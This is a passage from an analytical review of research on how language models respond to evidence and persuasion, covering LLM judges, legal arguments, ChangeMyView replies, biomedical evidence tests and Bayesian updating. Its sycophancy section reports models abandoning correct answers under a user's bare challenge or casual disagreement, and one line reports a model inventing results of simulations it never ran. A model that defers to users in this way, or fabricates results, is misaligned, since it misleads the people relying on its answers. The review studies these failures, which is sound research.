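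Knowing the answer reduced the effect but did not remove it. On a separate set of 70 easy questions, the judges got 93% right when they answered for themselves. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers shown alone and 77% of those shown with a persuasive explanation.

The effect varied between models. With explanations, the eight open models rejected wrong answers about 20 points less often, and four of the six proprietary models did so 4 to 13 points less often. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected wrong answers more often. Gemini was about as strict with real explanations as with the empty text, so their content had little effect on its verdicts. Luna became better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, but on a second set of images explanations made it more lenient too. All 14 judges ran with little or no hidden reasoning, but asking them to reason in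 writing before the verdict did not eliminate the effect.

Livelier explanations did not lower the rejection of wrong answers any more than a plain explanation did. A plain explanation lowered it by 13 points, one told as a story by about 12, and one using an ordinary person's testimonial by 9 to 11. Three models also rated how much rhetoric each persuasion technique had introduced, and the ratings had no correlation with the fall in rejections. This is the nearest thing to a test of vividness in models, and the results resemble the weak results of vividness experiments on people. It does not show whether a vivid anecdote would outweigh a dull statistic when the two conflict.

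### Legal arguments and their advocates

Two lawyers can have the same facts and law and still differ in how well they argue. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much this difference affects the decisions of models acting as judges. It used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, from England and Wales, and from Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of every case. Then 20 judge set-ups, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, decided the cases after reading one argument for each side, written by different advocates.

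Suttle and Lillis assigned advocates to sides at random, so if a judge's decisions depended only on the case, every advocate would win about half the time. In contests between the strongest and weakest advocates, the stronger one won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

A strong advocate might win by finding better legal points or by making the same points more convincingly. To separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis repeated the experiment after giving the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If weak advocates had been losing because they missed good points, the summary should have narrowed the gap between them and strong advocates. The advocate's identity mattered slightly less in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

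They also had an advocate that had seen the summary argue against a copy of itself that had not. The version with the summary won 51% to 68% of trials across the eight pairings of two advocates with four judges. Only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own, and the results are not fully independent because the judges decided the same cases.

Legal content therefore has some influence, but most of the gap between advocates remained when both sides had the same summary. Advocates given the same points can still differ in which they choose and how well they apply them to the facts. A good judge should respond to those differences, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole remaining gap to rhetoric.

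We can't tell from human opinion how much of the gap was deserved. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100, about 10 more than if they had flipped coins. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, and it was also the advocate that most persuaded the model judges. But neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although it persuaded the model judges least.

Swapping the order of the two arguments is a much cleaner test, because it leaves their wording unchanged. In contests between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, the swap changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Suttle and Lillis conclude that order substantially affects the models' decisions, but some of these changes are probably noise. With no arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro at its higher reasoning setting reached its usual verdict 92% of the time. Two runs of a model that consistent could disagree in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08,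 or 15%, of cases, which is more than the 11% of Gemini's decisions that changed after the swap. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its higher setting, the same calculation gives at most 6%, but 18% changed. If these models are about as consistent with arguments as without them, order clearly mattered for Claude but may not have mattered for Gemini.

### Deference to the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. When the user presents evidence, sycophancy can look like a response to how persuasive that evidence is, but it also occurs when there is no evidence. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that the question "Are you sure?", which has hardly any fluency or detail to respond to, made models of that time change between 32% (GPT-4) and 86% (Claude 1.3) of their first answers. Claude 1.3's accuracy fell by 27%.

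Even so, a model can change its answer after a bare challenge for reasons other than deference. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that the effect depends on how much the model may write before it answers again. When a model has room to reason, an uninformative challenge can prompt it to find its own mistake. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models yielded more often when their first answer was wrong, perhaps because they were less confident in it. Testers should therefore count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right, as *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) does for rebuttals with different kinds of support.

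*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested for deference more directly by giving eight models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, the same counterarguments in two settings. In one, a user raised the counterargument after the model had answered a multiple-choice question. In the other, the model saw its own answer and the counterargument side by side and chose the more accurate one. The counterarguments came from other models' genuine attempts at the question, and the first answer was correct in roughly half of the cases. The models accepted the counterargument more often when it came from a user. Its content was the same in both settings, so fluency and detail can't explain the difference.

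Kim and Khashabi also varied how much reasoning the rebuttal contained, giving all of it, leaving out half of the sentences, or giving only the final answer. Models accepted a rebuttal more readily when it included detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong. This may not be a mistake in weighing evidence, because a reader who can't check an argument may be right to give a detailed one some credit.

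The effect of tone is harder to defend. Casual remarks such as "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" swayed the models more than formal critiques did, although the remarks gave little or no justification. This suggests that the models were deferring to a person, but only the formal prompts told the model to take its earlier analysis into account, which may explain part of the difference.

Suttle and Lillis ran a similar comparison on their legal cases. Each judge first decided a case without hearing any arguments. It then received an argument for the other side, either in a fresh prompt or as a user's reply to its own decision. These are the results for five of the 20 set-ups:

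| Judge | Changed its decision, fresh prompt | Changed its decision, user's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, higher reasoning | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 29% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, higher reasoning | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 19% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 93% | 69% |

The conversation shows the model its earlier decision, which might make it keep that decision, as in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues. It also presents the argument as a user's disagreement, which might make the model change its decision. The user's disagreement clearly had the stronger effect in the Claude models, while the earlier decision apparently mattered more in GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B. A test that used only conversations would greatly overstate how convincing Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the arguments themselves.

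With a fresh prompt, the model has no earlier answer to defend and no user is openly disagreeing with it. In this setting, the large proprietary models changed 7% to 19% of their decisions, and the others changed 29% to 93%. Some change is reasonable because these were difficult cases and the argument may have raised a good point. But a model that changes 93% of its decisions after reading only one side is agreeing with almost any argument it is given.

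### Replies that changed people's minds

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark the replies that changed their mind. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used this record to compare models with people. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3, played the role of the poster and judged each reply separately.

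The models agreed with the posters on 54% to 59% of replies, when guessing would give 50%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, where 1 is perfect agreement. Low agreement doesn't show that the models judged badly, since a reply can change someone's mind without being good evidence.

Chen and colleagues estimated how several features of a reply affected its odds of success. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. Replies with more words that were not in the original post did better with people but worse with models. The result for models fits Wan and colleagues' finding that models favoured text close to the question. This preference may be a weakness, because a reply that introduces something new is more likely to contain evidence the poster hasn't already considered.

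Assertive words such as "certainly" were associated with slightly more success in persuading people but had no detectable effect on models. Du and colleagues found no clear effect of "definitely" on models, although "might be" made them less likely to accept a claim.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that models respond more than people do to formatting such as bullet points, but their figures don't support this. Formatting multiplied the odds of success by 1.06 for people and 1.05 for models. Only the models' figure was statistically significant, but significance was easier to reach for models because eight of them judged every reply, compared with one poster.

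Replies that relied on emotion alone changed the minds of 42% of posters but only 24% of the models on average, though these replies made up just 1% of the sample, or about 60 replies. All of these comparisons are also correlational. They use real replies that differ in content, so a longer reply may have succeeded because it contained more evidence.

Changing the model's role had a much larger effect than any of these features. When the models predicted whether a reply would change the poster's mind as outside observers, rather than playing the poster, all eight expected fewer successes. The share of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's judgements that accepted an unsuccessful reply fell from 38% to 9%, and the share that rejected a successful one rose from 8% to 38%. Chen and colleagues suggest that playing the poster makes a model more likely to give in to the person arguing with it, as in sycophancy.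 But an observer has to predict a stranger's behaviour, and may reasonably assume that people seldom admit online to changing their minds.

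## Testing models on scientific and medical evidence

The drug belumosudil raised the activity of the gene SGMS2 by 78% in one line of laboratory-grown cancer cells and by 11% in another. Both results were statistically significant. How likely is the drug to lower the gene's activity in a third line?

The likelihood ratio here depends on how similarly different cell lines respond to the same drug, which nobody knows exactly, whereas with coins it follows from the stated biases. The first finding's effect is both larger than the second's and much more certain, at nine times its standard error compared with 2.6 times. Statistical significance depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data, because quadrupling a sample halves the standard error. A small effect in a large study can therefore have the same p-value as a large effect in a small one.

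Real studies differ in design and relevance to the question as well as in sample size, and these often vary together. A tester who sees a model respond differently to two studies can't tell which difference caused it, and has no formula for the correct posterior. Researchers have instead compared models' answers with the results of further experiments and with the conclusions of experts who read the same studies.

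### Biological hypotheses with known outcomes

The belumosudil question comes from EDB-Bio, the set of test questions that Igoe and colleagues built for their 2026 study. They took real measurements from three public collections. To make each question, they hid one measurement, turned what it tested into a hypothesis, and used other measurements from the same collection as evidence.

| Collection | Form of the hypothesis | When the hidden result supports it |
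|---|---|---|
| Tahoe-100M: effects of drugs on cancer cells | A drug raises (or lowers) a gene's activity in a cell line | The change is significant, in the stated direction and above a minimum size |
| DepMap: effects of disabling genes in cancer cells | A cell line needs a gene in order to grow | Disabling the gene does at least half the harm of disabling a typical essential gene |
| GWAS Catalog: links between genetic variants and human traits | A variant raises (or lowers) a trait | The link is in the stated direction, with a p-value below 0.00000005 |

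Each hypothesis comes with up to 16 findings in random order. Biologists with doctorates ranked the kinds of finding by relevance. For the drug questions, they ranked results for the same drug in another cell line highest, then results for a drug with the same mechanism, then results for a different drug in the same cell line, and then a summary of the drug's overall effect on that line. More than a third of the findings in these questions are unrelated controls, and 88% are inconclusive, so a good reader should usually change their belief very little.

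For belumosudil, the evidence consisted of the two results above and five others, none of them significant. The hidden measurement showed a 47% rise in the gene's activity, so the hypothesis that the drug lowers it was wrong.

The hidden result is a real outcome, but it reduces the answer to yes or no. Another question asks whether a line of mesothelioma cells needs the gene DIS3L. In two other lines of the same cancer, disabling the gene scored −0.25 and −0.45, on a scale where the cutoff for needing it is −0.5. Even a reader who fully understood the biology could be unsure which side of the cutoff the hidden result would fall on. It did not support the hypothesis. Among unsupported hypotheses, about 67% in the drug questions and 85% in the other two collections failed because the hidden result was inconclusive, not because it went the opposite way.

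Igoe and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, both at high reasoning effort, and the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B with and without reasoning.

### Good rankings, poor probabilities

One measure of a forecast is how well it ranks hypotheses. The score is how often the model gave a randomly chosen supported hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing scores 0.5. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.752 and GPT-5.6-Sol 0.737, while Qwen3 scored 0.70 with reasoning and 0.66 without.

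The *Brier score* tests the probabilities themselves. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the hypothesis held up and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Half of the hypotheses in EDB-Bio held up. Claude scored 0.277 and GPT-5.6-Sol 0.288. For both models the whole margin of error is above 0.25, so they did worse than always answering 50%. Igoe and colleagues understate this when they say that the scores are not significantly better than that baseline.

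A model can rank hypotheses well and still get a poor Brier score. If it gives every true hypothesis a probability of 30% and every false one 10%, its ranking is perfect, but its Brier score is (0.7² + 0.1²)/2, or 0.25, the same as a model that gives every hypothesis 50%. The real models' probabilities were also mostly too low. Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, a term that is easy to misread because a forecast of 10% is a fairly confident prediction that the hypothesis will fail.

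Most of the problem was the scale of the answers. Igoe and colleagues rescaled and shifted each model's log-odds, using two numbers fitted separately for each collection. This lowered the Brier scores to 0.200 for Claude and 0.206 for GPT-5.6-Sol, with almost no change in the rankings.

The forecasts may be low for the good reason that such effects are rare. Only about 9% of the measurements in the drug collection are significant, and in DepMap's pairs of gene and cell line, the cell line needs the gene only about 10% of the time. EDB-Bio raises the share of supported hypotheses to half, but the standard prompt doesn't include this information. A model that starts at 10% therefore has odds nine times too low for this test before it reads any evidence. The GWAS Catalog, in contrast, consists mostly of significant links, and it is the only collection where Claude beat the constant answer, with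 a Brier score of 0.202, compared with 0.338 on the drug questions.

However, a mismatched prior probably does not fully explain the results. Igoe and colleagues also told the models to start from 50%, which made the probabilities somewhat more accurate but the rankings worse. The models may not have fully followed the instruction.

### Updates that were too large

On average, every model's belief rose after supporting findings, fell after opposing ones and changed little after inconclusive ones. A test of direction alone would have missed the models' error, which was in the size of their updates. The slope that compares outcomes with updates is 1 when the updates are the correct size and lower when a model over-updates. Qwen3 without reasoning scored 0.13, which means its log-odds moved about eight times as far as the outcomes justified. At that rate, it would roughly quadruple the odds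 after a finding that should have raised them by 20%. The best version of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues trained for the task scored 0.89, and Claude and GPT-5.6-Sol scored between the two. Noise in the stated probabilities makes the over-updating look larger than it is, by an unknown amount.

The same models made forecasts that were too low and updates that were too large. These errors can occur together because a forecast depends on both where the model starts and how far it moves. Suppose a model starts at 5% when it should start at 50%, then reads a finding that should double the odds. It quadruples them instead, from 1/19 to 4/19. Its update is twice as large as it should be in log-odds, yet its forecast is only 17%, when the correct answer is 67%. Overreacting doesn't reliably correct a low starting point, because the model will also lower its forecast too much when it reads an opposing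 finding.

Large updates also don't necessarily bring a model much closer to the truth. After all 16 findings, Claude Opus 5 had moved an average of 1.4 decibans towards the truth, which multiplies the odds of the right answer by only about 1.4. This was the smallest gain among the seven models in this part of the study, three of which were versions trained for the task. Qwen3 without reasoning moved furthest towards the truth, by 4.4 decibans, but it had the worst Brier score.

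On the DepMap questions, neither Claude nor GPT-5.6-Sol gave the right answer a clearly higher average probability with sixteen findings than with none. Both models still ranked the hypotheses well, scoring about 0.80. Some of that success may come from what they learned about genes in training rather than from the findings in the prompt, so a high ranking score is weak evidence that a model weighs new results properly.

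Igoe and colleagues also ran two tests of whether the models' updates were consistent with each other. In the first, they showed models one supporting and one opposing finding, separately and together. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the joint update differed from the sum of the separate updates by about 7.5 decibans, a factor of nearly six in the odds. The joint update should equal the sum exactly only if the findings are independent given the hypothesis, and findings about one gene in related cells may well overlap. But it is hard to believe that overlap justifies a gap that large.

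The second test changed the order of the findings, which should not affect the final belief. Earlier findings had more influence. Reasoning before answering reduced this advantage in Qwen3 by about half a deciban, or 12% in the odds. In the trained version with the largest order effect, the advantage was only about one deciban, a factor of 1.26 in the odds. Order therefore seems a much smaller problem here than the size of the updates.

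### Which findings moved the models most

The biologists' ranking helps check whether models respond to relevance, since a model should usually update more on more relevant findings. The models largely followed the ranking on DepMap but departed from it on the other two collections, often in the same way.

For the genetic questions, the biologists thought the best evidence was a different variant in the same gene linked to the same trait. Every model gave more weight than the biologists' ranking implies to links between the same variant and other traits. For the drug questions, all the models gave too little weight, by the biologists' standard, to other drugs with the same mechanism. The models that Igoe and colleagues had not trained also gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's overall effect. Claude in particular preferred these summaries to specific measurements of the gene in question.

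The models agree with each other, but they learned from much of the same text and could share a mistake. The ranking is also open to doubt, as Igoe and colleagues acknowledge. One of the seven findings in the belumosudil question concerns artesunate, a malaria drug, and is labeled "drug with same mechanism of action". The two drugs share only the broad category of inhibitors, and their more detailed entries name different targets. If many of the labels are this loose, a model is right to give such findings little weight.

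The ranking also ranks experiments by kind, not by result. A null result from a closely related experiment may justify a smaller update than a striking result from a less relevant one. The clearest disagreement is therefore probably Claude's preference for summaries, which describe thousands of genes and may not mention the one in the hypothesis.

### The conclusions of systematic reviews

In medicine, experts have already weighed the evidence on many questions. A *systematic review* gathers the studies on a treatment and judges what they show together. Cochrane, an international non-profit, publishes thousands of these reviews. Its reviewers use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence for each conclusion as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the rating for problems such as bias, imprecise estimates or conflicting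 results. The rating measures the weight of the evidence rather than its strength, so a treatment that appears to have a huge effect can still get a low rating if the studies are very poor.

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, turned conclusions from 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions, each comparing an outcome under one treatment with the same outcome under another. They gave 24 models the studies behind each conclusion, in full where the text was freely available and otherwise as abstracts. The models could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviewers' conclusions on 62% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60%. Models that reasoned before answering were not consistently better.

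Agreement rose steadily with the certainty of the evidence. The models did worst on the questions where the reviewers had called the effect uncertain. They rarely chose that answer and often confused it with "no difference".

One of these questions compares two policies for pupils who had been in contact with a Covid case, daily testing at school and ten days of isolation at home. DeepSeek V3 answered that infection rates did not differ, citing a ratio of 0.96 with a margin of error from 0.75 to 1.22. That range allows for anything from a quarter fewer infections to a fifth more. The reviewers called the effect uncertain because of this imprecision and because many test results for staff were missing. All 24 models got the question wrong, although the full text of the study was available to them. (DeepSeek V3 also used the figure for infections with symptoms, when the question was about all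 infections, so part of its mistake was careless reading.)

This is a failure to account for weight. A ratio near 1 from precise, complete data is good evidence that two policies work equally well, but the same ratio from poor data is little evidence either way. The questions blur this distinction somewhat, because Polzak and colleagues recorded "no significant difference" as "no difference", and a small study can miss a real difference.

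Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scepticism about weak evidence. The models' reluctance to answer "uncertain effect" supports this. Their fall in accuracy on low-certainty questions partly reflects the same reluctance, because the questions with uncertain answers are concentrated there. Weak evidence is also harder for anyone to interpret, and the study did not use a second team of reviewers to measure how often experts would agree with each other.

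The models were also sometimes too uncertain. All 24 again gave the wrong answer to a question about drainage after surgery, on which two trials had conflicting results. DeepSeek V3 answered that the effect was uncertain, but the reviewers had pooled the data and found no significant difference.

Agreement between studies may also influence models' answers. DeepSeek V3 matched the reviewers on 92% of questions when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, but on only 41% when none did. However, a study counted as agreeing if DeepSeek V3 itself reached the review's conclusion from that study alone. The 92% therefore mostly shows that when the model gets the right answer from each study separately, it usually also gets it from all of them together. The 41% may even reflect well on the model, because in those cases it reached the right conclusion from the studies together after failing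 to reach it from any one alone.

Polzak and colleagues also prompted models to classify each study's design and level of evidence before answering. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's overall accuracy fell by nearly 20 percentage points. The scale in the prompt mainly ranks types of study, from case reports up to combined analyses of randomised trials, so it would have helped little with the school question, where the problems were missing data and a wide margin of error. The models also answered from their own summaries of the studies, which may have left out such details.

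### Evidence grades inside the model

A model's activations might encode that evidence is weak even when its answers don't reflect it. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested this by giving 22 open models short medical claims, each with a known evidence grade on a four-step scale from high to very low. The prompts contained only the claim, not its grade or any study. Tayebi Arasteh trained a simple classifier to predict the grade from each model's activations, and separately asked the models to state the grade.

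In the median model, the classifier was right for 47% of the claims. The models' stated grades were right for only 22%, below the 25% expected from picking one of the four grades at random. The models seem to contain information about the correct grades that their answers don't reflect.

The accuracy figures are a poor guide, though. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 were graded "low", so always answering "low" would have scored 48.5%, slightly more than the classifier. Rank correlations are more informative because a constant answer can't produce a positive correlation. The classifier's predictions correlated with the true grades at 0.34, while the stated grades correlated at about −0.03, or 0.08 when the prompt included eight examples.

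The models also had little chance of giving the expected answer. About 96% of the graded claims come from a database of randomised trials, and their grades depend on how each trial's automatically estimated risk of bias compares with that of the other trials in the collection. The best group counts as "moderate", the middle group as "low" and the worst as "very low", whereas under GRADE a randomised trial would start at "high". The models had only one sentence about a trial's result, which doesn't show how carefully the researchers ran the trial or that even the best trials in the collection count only as "moderate". The classifier, by contrast, had learned this scheme from 14,425 examples.

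The classifier mostly picked up wording. A second classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in the claims had a ranking score of 0.79, compared with a median of 0.72 for the activation classifier, and adding the activations did not improve it for any model. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the activation classifier on claims from two grading systems and tested it on a third, its score fell to 0.52, which is about chance. Shifting the activations along the direction associated with the grade changed a model's expressed certainty no more than shifting them in a random direction. The activations therefore contain clues that correlate with the grades in this collection, but there is little sign that the models contain an accurate assessment of the evidence that is missing from their answers.

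### Changing one quality at a time

The older study by Kim and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o on constructed passages instead of real studies, which allowed more control. The stronger and weaker passages all contained the right answer. They could differ in their source, their amount of detail, how recent the findings were, or whether the findings came from a controlled experiment or a witness.

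For all four qualities, both models stated higher confidence after the stronger passage. Confidence measured by repeated sampling also rose overall, but token probabilities did not reliably follow the quality of the evidence.

Higher confidence did not always come with better answers. Recent findings and controlled experiments raised both the models' stated confidence and their accuracy, but reputable sources and more detail raised confidence while lowering accuracy. Both passages contained the right answer, so the models may have had more trouble finding it in the more elaborate text, as Kim and colleagues suggest for the detailed passages. Recency is also a doubtful sign of quality, because a new finding may be less secure than an old one that others have confirmed.

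The study also included irrelevant passages, which should have had no effect. When the passage belonged to a different question from the same set, GPT-3.5-turbo's average stated confidence fell from 85% to 71%, and GPT-4o's fell from about 93% to 86%. This resembles the dilution effect in people. But GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy also fell, from 67% to 53%, so some loss of confidence was appropriate. Passages from a different kind of question set had less effect, perhaps because the models could more easily tell they were irrelevant.

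Contradictions, in contrast, hardly affected confidence. Kim and colleagues took passages that supported the right answer and added false versions of about half their sentences. GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence stayed at about 94%, and GPT-4o's fell only from 99% to 98%. A reader with no other information should normally trust a text less if it contradicts itself. But both models could answer most of these questions without any passage, so they may have recognised which sentences were false.

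## Judging whether models move too much or too little

Igoe and colleagues concluded that models over-update on biological findings, and Kumaran and colleagues found that opposing advice moved a model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. Other researchers have concluded that models under-update. These conclusions conflict only if each is meant to hold for models and evidence in general. They could all be correct for the models and evidence tested, or some could result from how the researchers measured updates.

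### Findings of under-updating

Imran and colleagues compared models' updates with the updates implied by the models' own likelihoods. They tested *base models*, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5). The largest had about 15 billion parameters. Larger models tended to have higher coherence, which is the correlation between expected and observed updates. Coherence and the logarithm of the number of parameters had a correlation of 0.906. More coherent models also scored better on four of six standard tests of ability.

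The models did less well on the size of their updates, which were typically between 0.50 and 0.74 times as large as their likelihoods implied. These ratios come from dividing the slope that Imran and colleagues report for each of the ten models by its correlation. For the largest Qwen model, this gives 0.482/0.743, or 0.65. The slopes alone are all below 0.5, but they exaggerate the shortfall because many updates didn't match the expected ones at all, and between 24% and 36% of updates went the opposite way. Imran and colleagues could not explain the shortfall, and they warn against assuming that larger or instruction-trained models share it.

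In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) also found that models update too little, in this case after news. They ran the EvolveCast test on 1,613 pairs of a forecasting question and a news item, using three small reasoning models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) and three similar models without the reasoning training. Each model made one forecast as of the day the question opened and another as of the day of the news. Yuan and colleagues call the models' shifts "heavily underresponsive" compared with those of the human forecasters on Metaculus.

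Their figures don't show whether models move too much or too little. They measured the size of a model's movement by the squared gap between it and the crowd's movement. If the crowd rises by 10 points, a model that stays put and a model that rises by 20 get the same score. Jhang notes that the main results don't directly compare how far models and people moved.

The crowd had also seen everything published since the question opened, while the model in the main test saw one item, so even a perfect model would often move less than the crowd. When Yuan and colleagues supplied all the news items they had collected for the period, the two larger reasoning models matched the crowd's direction less often than before. They also moved more often when the crowd had stayed still, which unresponsive models would not do.

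The answer scale was also too coarse to capture small revisions. The models rated each event from 1 to 10 and so could not express a move from 60% to 65%, the paper's own example of a sensible revision. When the researchers asked directly whether the news should push the forecast up, down or neither, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed with the crowd in 49% of cases, compared with 34% when they inferred the direction from its two ratings. The study is decent evidence that small models follow a crowd poorly, but it provides little evidence on whether they move too far or not far enough.

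### Updates that shrink during a game

The best evidence for under-updating comes from games, because the tester knows how much each observation should count. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models play against an opponent who chose action A or B in every round. The opponent was one of two types, and each type chose A with a different probability. If one type chooses A 70% of the time and the other 30%, every A multiplies the odds that the opponent is the first type by 2.33, whether it comes in round 2 or round 15.

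The researchers measured the models' beliefs by asking the models directly and by training a simple classifier to predict the opponent's type from the models' activations. In Llama 3.1 70B, the beliefs the classifier recovered moved by about the right amount in the early rounds (a slope near 1) and by too little later on. By round 10, the correlation between these updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its starting value. Updates also shrank in Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, and in two other games, a form of poker and a word game with a hidden impostor. In the early rounds, the models' stated beliefs followed Bayes' rule less closely than the recovered ones.

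A model would behave in much this way if it judged the opponent by the share of A's so far and neglected the number of rounds. One move can change that share by half in the second round but by at most a tenth in the tenth, although it should shift the log-odds by the same amount in both. The under-updating would then come from neglect of sample size, which Tversky and Griffin found in people. This is only a guess about these models, and the classifier could be partly responsible, since a simple classifier may detect a share more easily than a running total.

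Another result supports this. In the simulated trials in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, the probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. If the weak evidence also pointed to guilt, the probability should have risen slightly. Averaging the evidence instead of adding it up would produce this error.

### Findings of overreaction

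The five newer models that Akke and colleagues tested on chemical and biological experiments all changed their beliefs too much in response to the results and then tended to reverse them, even after the correction for noise. It made no difference whether the prompt named the real chemicals or replaced them with meaningless options such as cars and trees. The first batch of results moved beliefs about three times as far as later batches did.

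The finding that the models overreacted is more secure than the estimate of how much. Another model extracted their beliefs from their written reasoning, and those beliefs were overconfident when compared with the true results. Akke and colleagues could not tell whether the overconfidence came from the models themselves or from the model that extracted their beliefs. They found the same overreaction when they inferred beliefs from the models' choices, but choices can also exaggerate changes in belief. An experimenter who thinks one solvent is 60% likely to be the best may use it in every test, then stop using it completely when the probability falls to 40%.

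Forecasting experiments find both errors at once. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave eleven models a task designed for people, in which they predict the next day's demand for a product from past demand. The measure is how much of the latest error a forecaster corrects:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (actual demand − old forecast)

In a stable market, the daily ups and downs are noise, so the correct α is 0. In the unstable market of this experiment, most changes last, and the correct α is 0.94.

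| Forecaster | α, stable market (correct: 0) | α, unstable market (correct: 0.94) | Difference (correct: 0.94) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.358 | 0.709 | 0.351 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.403 | 0.515 | 0.112 |
| GPT-4 | 0.164 | 0.331 | 0.167 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.152 | 0.261 | 0.109 |

All eleven models overreacted in the stable market and underreacted in the unstable one, as people do. The correct answers make this pattern hard to avoid. Any positive reaction counts as overreaction when the correct α is 0, and almost any moderate reaction counts as underreaction when it is 0.94. A program that used an α of 0.3 for every series would make both errors.

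The last column is more informative because it shows how far each forecaster adapted to the market. People adapted by about a third of the correct amount, Llama by slightly more, and DeepSeek by about an eighth. This is the system neglect that Massey and Wu described, and it is more severe in three of these four models than in people. Zhang and colleagues used older models and left out those that reason before answering, so current models might do much better.

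Bini and colleagues tested a different kind of series and found a more favourable result for large models. Each value was a fraction ρ of the previous one plus random noise. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50 above average, the best forecast for the next is 10 above average. A forecaster who says 25 is acting as if ρ were 0.5, and so overreacts to the latest value. The models made forecasts from a chart of 40 past values, and Bini and colleagues used these forecasts to calculate the ρ that each model seemed to assume.

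Forecasts of the next value by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied a ρ close to the true one. Those by three models that the researchers class as smaller, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, implied too high a ρ, especially when the true one was low. People make the same mistake. The large models also made it when the prompt identified the kind of process that generated the series, even though this information doesn't change people's forecasts.

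The large models also appeared to overreact when they forecast five steps ahead. This bias may be real, but the evidence is less convincing because the way of measuring ρ makes trivial errors look large when ρ is low. Over five steps, the correct weight on the latest value is ρ to the fifth power, so the researchers take a fifth root to recover the ρ a model assumes. If the true ρ is 0.2, the correct weight is 0.0003. A model that uses 0.03 would be measured as assuming a ρ of 0.5, even though its forecast is off by only 1.5 when the latest value is 50 above average.

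### The standard and the readout

These are the main findings side by side, with the standard that each study used and the way it measured belief.

| Study | Reported error | Standard | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imran and colleagues | Too little | The model's own likelihoods | Token probabilities |
| Yuan and colleagues | Too little | Movement of a human crowd | Ratings from 1 to 10; token probabilities |
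| Sobotka and colleagues | About right, then too little | Known likelihoods | Activations; stated beliefs |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Too much after opposing advice | Stated accuracy of the adviser | Token probabilities |
| Igoe and colleagues | Too much | Outcomes | Stated probabilities |
| Akke and colleagues | Too much | Unpredictability of correct updates | Written reasoning; choices |
| Zhang and colleagues | Both | Best possible α | Forecasts |
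| Bini and colleagues | About right or too much | True ρ | Forecasts |

A difference in standards could fully reconcile the results of Imran and Igoe. Suppose a finding should double the odds of a claim. A model overestimates the evidence, assigning the finding ten times the probability if the claim is true as if it is false, but then multiplies the odds by only 4. In log-odds, this update is twice as large as it should be when judged by outcomes, but only 0.6 times as large as it should be when judged by the model's own likelihoods.

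Some models do give likelihoods that are far too extreme, such as the infinite likelihood ratios that Vitali and Banaji found. The reconciliation is therefore possible but untested, because Imran and Igoe studied none of the same models and nobody seems to have applied both standards to the same updates.

The choice of standard can't explain the whole conflict, because Kumaran and Sobotka both used known probabilities and still found opposite errors. The type of readout doesn't consistently predict the direction of the error either, since Imran and Kumaran both used token probabilities and also disagree about it. The readout matters more within particular studies, especially EvolveCast, where the ten-step scale was too coarse to record many of the changes.

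Whether a model can calculate before it answers may matter more than either. The models Filbry and colleagues tested came close to the exact posterior in the protein test only when they could reason. On a harder version that nobody could solve by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the output of simulations it had never run, but it matched the correct answers closely once it could run code. A model that "over-updates" in one mode may therefore not do so in another.

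### Noise and the direction of the regression

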